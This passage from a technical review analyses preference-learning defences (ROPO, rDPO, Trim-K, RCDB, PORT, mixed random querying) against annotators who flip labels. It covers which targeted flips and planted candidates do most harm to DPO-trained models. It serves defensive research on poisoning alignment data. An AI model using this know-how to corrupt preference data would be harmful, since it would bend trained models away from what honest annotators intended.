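| Conservative DPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

ROPO lost much less than DPO as the noise grew, but only part of its advantage came from the loss. On UltraFeedback with 40 per cent of labels flipped, changing the loss alone raised DPO's score from 82.7 to 86.3, and adding filtering raised it to 88.1. With no added noise, changing the loss alone lowered the score from 90.6 to 89.2. All these flips were random and the datasets were fixed in advance, so the experiments measure resistance to careless annotators better than resistance to malicious ones.

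### Removing the pairs whose flips could do most harm

Yang and colleagues tested several robust losses against chosen flips when they evaluated their own defence. The defence, Trim-K, removes the K pairs with the highest harm scores, β‖x‖, without trying to identify false labels. A softer version keeps all pairs but multiplies the loss of the pair at rank r, for r up to K, by

exp(−(K+1−r)/τ),

so the top-ranked pair loses the most influence and τ controls how gradually the weights rise.

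The guarantee covers every set of up to K label flips. It bounds the difference between the gradient on the attacked, trimmed data and the gradient on the full honest data by the sum of two errors. The first comes from discarding honest labels. The second comes from flips on the remaining pairs and is at most Kδ/(N−K), where δ is the highest score left after trimming. If training stays within a bounded region around the reference model, the resulting error in θ also stays bounded, however long training continues.

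This guarantee does not prove that trimming beats plain DPO. If S is the sum of the K highest scores, K flips can change plain DPO's average gradient by at most S/N. The formula that the paper gives for trimming's total error is

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N−K),

which is never smaller than S/N. Trimming can only win if discarding honest labels does much less harm than the formula allows. Yang and colleagues say that the bound does not rank the methods.

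In the main experiment, the attacker flipped the labels on 48,000 of 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, or 30 per cent, which the researchers describe as a severe stress test. The policies used 384 fixed text features. The table gives the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, between the policy trained on honest labels and each defended policy. Zero would mean that the attack and defence together had not changed the policy.

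| Method | Random flips | Flips on the pairs with the highest scores | Flips aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference model | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with the penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO with e = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
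| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The developers using rDPO knew the exact flip rate, which they would not know in practice. The policy trained with rDPO was four times closer to the honest policy than the one trained with plain DPO under random flips, but nearly four times further away under the targeted attack. At e = 0.3, each flip the attacker chooses has 2.5 times its normal effect on the gradient, without the compensation that rDPO relies on when errors are random.

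Dr. DPO is an existing loss that discounts labels with high loss. Under random flips it was twice as far from the honest policy as plain DPO, and under the targeted attack nearly four times as far. One explanation is that the model first learns the attacker's labels and then treats the honest labels that contradict them as errors. This result is relevant to ROPO because, with the setting that Yang and colleagues used, minimising Dr. DPO's loss over a whole dataset is mathematically the same as minimising ROPO's added term. The experiment did not include the rest of ROPO, such as its filter.

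Trim-K worked best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Under the targeted attack, it removed only 42 per cent of the flipped pairs, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. Most of the improvement under that attack came from the penalty. WDPO, a method for data that differ from the conditions of use, had the smallest error under the same attack, but even on clean labels it ended 0.096 away from the plain DPO policy.

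The defences were less worthwhile against smaller attacks. In a second experiment with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the regularised defences ended up further from the honest policy than undefended DPO when the attacker flipped 5 per cent of labels. On Stanford Human Preferences the distance was 0.030 with the defences and 0.015 without, measured on two responses per prompt instead of 100. At 20 per cent the order reversed, with 0.038 for Trim-K with the penalty and 0.076 for plain DPO. For developers who expect one malicious annotator in twenty, these defences may therefore move the policy further from the honest one than the attack would.

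All of these datasets were complete before the attack and training began. Developers could apply the method to labels from an active loop, since the scores depend only on features. The guarantee would then compare the defended model with what honest labels on the same pairs would have produced, so it would not cover damage from false labels that had already changed which pairs the loop queried.

Trimming also interferes with information-based selection. In the four-pair pool, Trim-K would first discard pair 4, the pair that APO's theoretical rule would select for labeling. Removing a fixed number of pairs also takes a larger share of the labels from a small active dataset than from a large random one.

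### Discounting labels on high-leverage pairs

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* applies a discount based on leverage and lets the attacker react to each query. Its algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), gives the label on feature difference x the weight

w = min(1, τ / √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)).

Σ is a conservative version of the information matrix. It starts as a multiple of the identity, and each earlier pair adds w x xᵀ/κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1−p)), as in the earlier discussion of APO (the paper uses κ for the reciprocal). Pairs in directions that earlier labels have covered keep full weight. The weight of a pair in a new direction is reduced in proportion to the square root of its leverage.

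Measured against the model's remaining uncertainty, one flipped label contributes at most w√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), and the weight w is chosen to keep this at or below τ. C false labels therefore contribute at most τC. The paper sets τ = √(κd)/C, which makes the attacker's total contribution about as large as the error from randomness in honest labels.

If C is known, the regret (the reward lost while learning) over T rounds is at most of order

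κ(d√T + dC),

ignoring logarithms. The paper also proves that, for any algorithm, some problem forces a regret of this same order, so no method can improve on the dependence on C in the general case. The two terms are equal when C = √T. Over 10,000 rounds, an attacker can thus give about 100 false answers, or 1 per cent, before the attack becomes the larger source of loss. If C is unknown, the developers choose a tolerance, and the bound guarantees nothing when the attacker exceeds it.

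The lower bound uses a response curve flatter than the sigmoid. For the sigmoid, a second algorithm removes κ from the √T term but not from the C term. The paper explains that the attacker can wait for a clear pair, where p(1−p) is smallest. A pool with such pairs has a much larger κ, and so a much larger C term. The bound therefore allows the most harm from false labels on clear pairs, the reverse of the pattern under ROPO.

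The following weights are for the four-pair pool with τ = 0.25 and still use the diagonal matrix with entries 20 and 2 in place of Σ.

| Pair | Leverage | Weight | Change in the pair's own margin from a flip, without weight | With weight | Weighted D-optimal score, without weight | With weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.175 | 0.60 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.044 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
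| 3 | 0.500 | 0.35 | 0.500 | 0.177 | 0.052 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.209 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

A flip on pair 4 does 70 per cent less damage, but an honest label there also gives 70 per cent less information. Pair 3, which the D-optimal step would select, loses almost two thirds of its value and falls behind pair 1. Similarly, RCDB's selection rule adds a bonus for pairs with a large √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x), but RCDB then discounts the answers on those pairs.

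Developers can recover the lost information by asking more questions in the same direction. Suppose Σ starts at 1 in one direction, a label with full weight adds 0.25, and τ is again 0.25. New labels reach full weight once Σ is 16, which takes about 97 labels with the discount and 60 without it. By the same calculation, the discount at most roughly doubles the number of labels needed to reach that point, however small Σ is at the start.

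The discount is less useful where annotators label a direction only once, as with the odd prompt in Das and colleagues' pool. With τ = 0.25 and the same regularisation as before, the label on that prompt has a weight of 0.08. After an honest label, the model gives the better response a 58 per cent chance, compared with 84 per cent without the discount. After a false label, it gives that response 42 per cent, compared with 16. The discount makes the prediction more cautious, but the one label still decides which response the model prefers.

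The weights may have no effect in large models. With 4,096 features, margins of up to 4 and the paper's recommended settings, an expected 20 false labels gives τ ≈ 24. The largest possible value of √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) is then 4, so every label keeps full weight. The weights discount labels only when the developers expect more than about 120 false labels, because below that number the theorem's allowance for noise in honest labels exceeds the harm the false labels could do.

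### Flip rates that depend on the pair

ROPO and rDPO assume that every pair has the same chance of a false label. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also studies noise concentrated on close pairs. In its model, an annotator picks the truly better response with probability sigmoid(a·m*), where m* is the true margin in that response's favour and a sets how consistent annotators are. The chance of a flipped label is one minus this probability, so it approaches one half as m* approaches zero. At a = 1 this is ordinary Bradley-Terry disagreement, so the model counts as flips some answers that are treated as honest in the rest of this analysis.

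PORT assigns weights to individual tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. The idea is that a rejected response can contain correct passages. By minimising an upper bound on the error in the gradient, Zhu and colleagues derive a weight proportional to

exp(−λ η ‖g‖),

where η is the pair's flip probability, g is the gradient of the token's contribution to the margin, and λ sets the strength of the discount. For a whole pair in the linear model, the equivalent of η‖g‖ is η‖x‖, the chance of a flip multiplied by the size of the shift it would cause.

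The next table shows this pair-level version applied to the four-pair pool, with λ = 1 and flip probabilities calculated from the model's margins at a = 1. It also lists ROPO's weights for a false answer.

| Pair | Margin | Flip probability | PORT's formula | ROPO, false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

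PORT gives the least weight to the close pairs that uncertainty sampling would choose, while ROPO gives them the most. But PORT's down-weighting could largely disappear in an actively selected dataset. Its weights must average 1, so if uncertainty sampling has collected only close pairs with feature differences of similar length, they all get a weight near 1.

The formula also requires η, which developers don't know, and a gradient for every token, which takes a lot of computation. The practical version of PORT instead uses the ranks of the tokens' probabilities within a batch. The paper shows that when noise is concentrated on close pairs, small discounts reduce the gradient error if a is below 1, that is, if annotators are less consistent than the model's predictions imply. At a = 1, the terms behind this result cancel.

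A weight based on flip probability also doesn't account for consistent bias on tied pairs. If some annotators always favour the longer response, the flip probability on these pairs can stay at 50 per cent while the labels become biased towards length.

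## Mixing in random queries and what it costs in labels

Changing the loss can't help with pairs that the selection rule never chooses. Developers can give those pairs a chance of being labeled by using mixed selection, in which an active rule chooses most of the queries and the rest are drawn at random from the pool. If the random share r is 0.25 and a round has 100 queries, the rule chooses 75 pairs and the other 25 are drawn at random.

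### What the random queries protect

Random queries set a lower bound on the information matrix H. If a share r of N labels is random, those labels alone contribute about r times the matrix that N random labels would give, and the active labels can only add to it. The leverage of any pair is therefore at most about 1/r times its value under fully random selection. At r = 0.25, under any active rule, a flipped label can move the margin of its own pair at most about four times as far as it would in a random dataset of the same size.

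This floor covers only the directions that a random sample is likely to reach. In the pool that Das and colleagues constructed, 25 random queries from 10,000 prompts would have a 0.25 per cent chance of including the odd prompt, so only the active rule protects the model in that direction.

Random queries also return to regions where the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier pool with two kinds of pair, one false label gave every clear pair a margin of −1.63, and uncertainty sampling then kept selecting ties. If half the pairs in that pool are clear and r = 0.25, each query has a one in eight chance of selecting a clear pair, so the average wait is eight queries. One honest label on a clear pair is enough for uncertainty sampling to start selecting clear pairs by itself. If only 2 per cent of the pairs were clear, the average wait would be 200 queries, and a project with 100 labels would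 more likely than not use them all before reaching a clear pair.

Labels on randomly chosen pairs can also reveal such errors, because the pairs come from the same distribution as the pool. Suppose the model gives its preferred response a 98 per cent chance on a large group of pairs. If that figure is accurate, the labels on about 2 of 100 randomly chosen pairs in the group will contradict the model. If the model has the order backwards on a tenth of the pairs, about 12 will. If one annotator in twenty reverses every answer, the two counts become about 7 and 15, which are harder to tell apart but still different.

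Finally, random queries limit how much an attacker can steer the selection. A false label can redirect only the active share of later queries, and planted candidates can fill only that share plus the few random places they get by chance. This limit would have mattered for Müller and Böttinger's learner, which used its whole query budget on planted items in its worst runs. It matters less when there are few planted items. If a rule would put 45 planted pairs in a batch of 100, most of them could still fit into the 75 places the rule fills under mixed selection.

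### Mixed strategies against planted points

The 2017 experiment in *Adversarial Learning* tested mixed strategies on a linear classifier with two classes. It defines p as the probability that a query comes from a second rule instead of uncertainty sampling, so p = 0 means strict uncertainty sampling. The second rule can be either random sampling or maximum expected utility (MEU), but the paper explains its mixed results by the use of MEU. MEU picks the example whose label should most increase the retrained classifier's average probability for the correct classes, using the current model's predictions where it has no label.

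The annotators in this experiment were honest. Another group's 2014 attack appears to have relied on wrong labels for the planted points, and its attacker knew the true distribution of the data. The 2017 experiment dropped both assumptions to test whether correctly labelled points could do harm by their position alone.

In the first test, each class was a round cloud of points in a plane. The learner began with ten labelled points and a pool of 190, and it retrained after every query. The attacker knew the labelled data, the pool and the current boundary. Before each query, the attacker projected all the training points onto that boundary and planted the projected point with the lowest expected utility. The second test used 784-pixel images of handwritten fives and sixes, and some of the planted images looked like the two digits on top of each other. Each result is an average over ten runs.

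| Strategy | With planted points | Without planted points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling alone (p = 0) | Higher error for the first 15 queries in the plane; a much longer delay and the worst result on digits | Best strategy on digits |
| Mixed, p from 0.25 to 0.75 | Lower error as p rises, in both tests | Little difference between values of p |
| MEU alone (p = 1) | Fastest improvement at first, then a worse final boundary | A worse final boundary |
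| Random alone | Little affected, but less accurate in the plane than the mixed strategies | Poor on digits |

The paper reports that in two dimensions, the planted points "effectively only" delayed convergence. Once the boundary was nearly right, correctly labelled points near it could even help refine it. According to the paper, wrong labels would probably make the loss of accuracy last, so its experiment is milder than an attack by malicious annotators.

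A larger p helps because fewer of the new labels go to planted points. On the digits, strict uncertainty sampling picked the planted image every time. MEU should avoid planted points, because the attacker chooses ones with low expected utility and MEU selects for high expected utility. The planted share of the new labels is then about 1 − p, which is 75 per cent at p = 0.25 and 25 per cent at p = 0.75.

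A random second rule would probably avoid most planted points too, since they would make up at most about a tenth of the pool after 20 queries. But when there is no attack, mixing in random queries might take more extra labels than mixing in MEU did, because MEU is an active rule and random selection did poorly on the digits without an attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence that mixing weakens an attack than that random queries add few labels.

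### The price of a random share

Mixing in random queries takes more labels because each random label adds less information. In the earlier comparison of equal labels and equal accuracy, an active label added 0.25 to H and a random one 0.1. If a share r of the queries is random, the average label adds 0.25(1 − r) + 0.1r, so reaching the same H takes 1/(1 − 0.6r) times as many labels as active selection alone.

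| Random share r | Information per label | Labels needed for H = 10 | Extra labels compared with r = 0 | Movement of the estimate if 5% of labels are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 40 | – | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.235 | 43 | 6% | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.213 | 47 | 18% | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0.175 | 57 | 43% | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.138 | 73 | 82% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 100 | 150% | 0.50 |

Making a quarter of the queries random requires about 18 per cent more labels than active selection alone, but still saves 53 of the 60 labels that active selection saves. Making three quarters of them random (p = 0.75), which worked well against planted images, would require 82 per cent more labels than active selection alone.

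The last column shows a second drawback of mixing. Labels from random queries add less information on average, so flipping the same share of labels moves the estimate further as r grows. Mixing protects against redirection and planted candidates, but in this calculation it slightly increases the direct damage of each false label. A developer who uses uncertainty sampling and worries only about direct damage therefore has no reason to mix.

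The 18 per cent figure depends on the assumed ratio of 0.1 to 0.25, but the worst case is easy to bound. Random labels never remove information, so the project has enough labels once it has as many active ones as it would need without random queries. If a fraction r of the queries are random, this takes at most 1/(1 − r) times as many labels, or a third more at r = 0.25.

Fully random selection has no such limit. In the earlier pool from Zhao and Jun, with 100 separate pairs and one near-tie, it needs about 10,000 labels because only one query in a hundred goes to the near-tie. Their greedy rule needs about 200, and a mixture with r = 0.25 would need at most about 270.

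### Importance weights and false answers

Mixed selection still gives the model more labels from some regions than from others. CALruption corrects for this with importance weighting, which divides each label's loss by the probability that the learner requested it.

Suppose a learner goes through 2,000 pairs, half of them close and half clear. It queries every close pair and each clear pair with probability 0.05, which gives 1,000 close labels and about 50 clear ones. The clear labels each get a weight of 20, so together they represent all 1,000 clear pairs.

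A false answer on a clear pair also gets a weight of 20, so it shifts the gradient by 20x instead of x. If an attacker flips 20 of the clear labels, they make up 1.9 per cent of all labels but 20 per cent of the total weight. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, because annotators can see which pairs are clear, and the learner rarely asks about those.

Large weights reduce the effective sample size even when everyone is honest. These 1,050 labels are equivalent to about 190 equally weighted ones by the usual formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Developers could cap the weights at 5 to limit a false answer to five times its normal effect, but the clear pairs would then count for only a quarter of their proper weight.

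Importance weighting fails in a different way when the rule always takes the top-ranked pair. In a pool of 10,000 pairs with r = 0.25, the top pair has a 75 per cent chance of being the next query, compared with 0.01 per cent under random selection. Its weight is the second probability divided by the first, about 0.0001, while every other pair gets a weight of 4. The active labels would have almost no effect on the weighted fit. Importance weighting therefore suits rules that spread their queries over many pairs with known probabilities, as CALruption does.

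Many developers can leave the weights out. If the Bradley-Terry model with the chosen features describes the annotators correctly, an unweighted fit approaches the true θ as labels accumulate, because the chance of each answer doesn't depend on why the learner asked. Weights matter when the model is too simple, as in the earlier example where uneven counts of honest labels led DPO to reverse the order of three responses. In that case, the selection rule biases an unweighted fit, but a weighted fit is more vulnerable to a few false answers.

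### How many labels active selection has saved

Using 18 per cent more labels to protect the savings from active query selection makes sense only if those savings exist. Published comparisons disagree on whether they do, and none of them included malicious annotators.

| Study | Models, data and budget | Source of the labels | Active compared with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2; 5,000 pairs | A sentiment classifier | More accurate with 5% of the pairs than random selection with 40% |
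| Das and colleagues, dialogue | Gemma-2B; up to 4,000 labels from 8,000 pairs | A reward model with 7 billion parameters | More accurate reward model; its policy's answers won 60% of comparisons |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B; summaries and long answers; 50 labels per round | Reward models trained on human preferences | Higher average reward with ActiveDPO |
| Oh and colleagues | Four models with up to 7 billion parameters; 10,000 examples in each of three settings | Automatic judges, from a small classifier to GPT-5 | No consistent gain |
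| *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* | Small networks; 12 control tasks; 60 queries after 8 initial labels | Simulated annotators, then crowd workers | Clear gain for three of five methods with simulated answers, none with crowd answers |

The largest saving in labels came from the film-review experiment, where 250 actively chosen labels did better than 2,000 random ones. That experiment used a small model and a classifier with a simple, consistent preference for positive sentiment. Das and colleagues then trained one policy on a reward model that used 10 per cent of the pairs, chosen actively, and another on a reward model that used 40 per cent, chosen at random. The first policy won 60 per cent of comparisons.

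Das and colleagues ran their second test on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, using a pool whose composition favoured active selection. They sorted about 17,300 pairs of responses by the difference in reward between the two. The difference was less than 1 either way in about 43 per cent of pairs and more than 3 in 19 per cent. In the pool of 8,000 pairs that they built, these shares were 56 and 12.5 per cent. They say that this pool highlights the value of careful selection and that random sampling is more likely to do badly on it. The saving could be smaller in a pool with the original proportions.

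Zhao and Jun report that their methods consistently improved on earlier ones in reward-model accuracy and best-of-N sampling, on both real preference datasets and synthetic data. Their theory also suggests why label savings vary so much. If every pair has its own feature and all the true margins are equal, spreading the queries evenly is already the best plan, so an active rule saves no labels. Changing one margin from 1 to 0.1 in a pool of 100 such pairs creates the fiftyfold gap described above.

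### Why the results differ

The clearest difference between studies is their use of crowd workers. In *Subspace Inference*, simulated annotators compared two stretches of a robot's or agent's movement and erred on roughly 5 to 15 per cent of pairs. With real crowd workers, none of the five methods fitted the answers well, even with random queries. The paper's explanation is that the workers probably had several distinct preferences, while each method tried to fit a single one. An active rule can't save many labels when more labels would not fix the model.

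Consistent annotators don't guarantee an advantage for active selection either, because Oh and colleagues also used automatic judges. They suggest that modern language models need little steering and already generate informative responses during training, which would make a random pair nearly as useful as a chosen one. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to perform alike on very noisy data and to differ less on larger models.

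But Lin and colleagues found a gain with models of similar size that also generated new responses in every round. The selection rule may explain much of the difference. Oh and colleagues tested only the two-stage rule, which ends by choosing the pairs with the largest margins. In Lin and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, this rule did well in the first round but then did worse than random selection. They argue that the model's predictions on large-margin pairs are usually right by the later rounds, so labeling those pairs adds little. The negative result from Oh and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence against the two-stage rule than against ActiveDPO.

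The evaluation could also favour ActiveDPO, because Lin and colleagues used the same reward model to label the pairs and to score the trained model's answers. Such scores can be misleading. Oh and colleagues found that, with a weak judge, some of their models won more than 90 per cent of comparisons with the starting model while their accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Lin and colleagues report no similar benchmark check, so part of ActiveDPO's advantage could be a better fit to that reward model.

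The benefit of active queries also depends on the learning method. *Subspace Inference* measured how well each method predicted held-out preferences over the whole run. Active queries raised the score by 0.12 for an ensemble of five networks, the largest gain among the five methods, but by only 0.01 for the paper's own method, which is within the range of chance. When both used active queries, the paper's method scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Even with random queries, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with active queries, so switching from the ensemble to the paper's method helped more than giving the ensemble active queries.

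The clear gains in that study also depended on selecting queries by mutual information, which is equivalent to BALD. With predictive entropy or disagreement between models as the selection rule, the two best learning methods did no better than with random queries. Entropy, the rule closest to uncertainty sampling, was the weakest of the three.

Besides saving labels, active selection avoided a large average drop in benchmark accuracy when Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With random queries, some runs collapsed, and accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, with a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. With the two-stage rule, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models, and the rule never produced a meaningful gain in win rate.

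### When random selection is the better bargain

Random selection is the better choice if active queries save few labels, because active selection exposes developers to redirection and planted candidates. The evidence suggests the saving is small when many people with different tastes supply the answers, or when developers fine-tune a capable model on its own fresh responses with a rule that seeks large margins. The saving can be worth protecting when one consistent expert gives the answers, the model starts out weak, or the pool contains rare but important kinds of pair.

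The choice between active and random queries can also depend on computing time. In Oh and colleagues' tests, each cycle of querying and training took about 20 times as long with the two-stage rule as with random selection. In *Subspace Inference*, active queries increased the fastest method's running time by only about 22 per cent, from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes. Lin and colleagues argue that human labels usually cost far more than the computation needed to choose them. That argument holds only if the rule reduces the number of labels, and it is weaker when an AI judge supplies the answers cheaply.

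Labels for randomly chosen queries are also easier to reuse. Lin and colleagues trained two versions of Gemma-2B on different texts and gave them the same three sets of preference data. The set that produced the best win rate for one version produced the worst for the other. Labels for queries chosen actively for one model may therefore suit the next model poorly, and the developers would have to pay for new ones.

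Developers who don't know which case they are in can start by choosing half of the queries at random and half actively. They can then train one model on each half, using equal numbers of labels, and compare the two on a separate random sample. With 500 test answers and accuracy near 75 per cent, each model's margin of error is about ±4 points, so this test can detect a large saving in labels but not a small one. Malicious annotators barely distort the comparison if they cannot tell which answers belong to the test. Reversing 5 per cent of the test answers, for example, shrinks a true gap of 5 points to 4.5.
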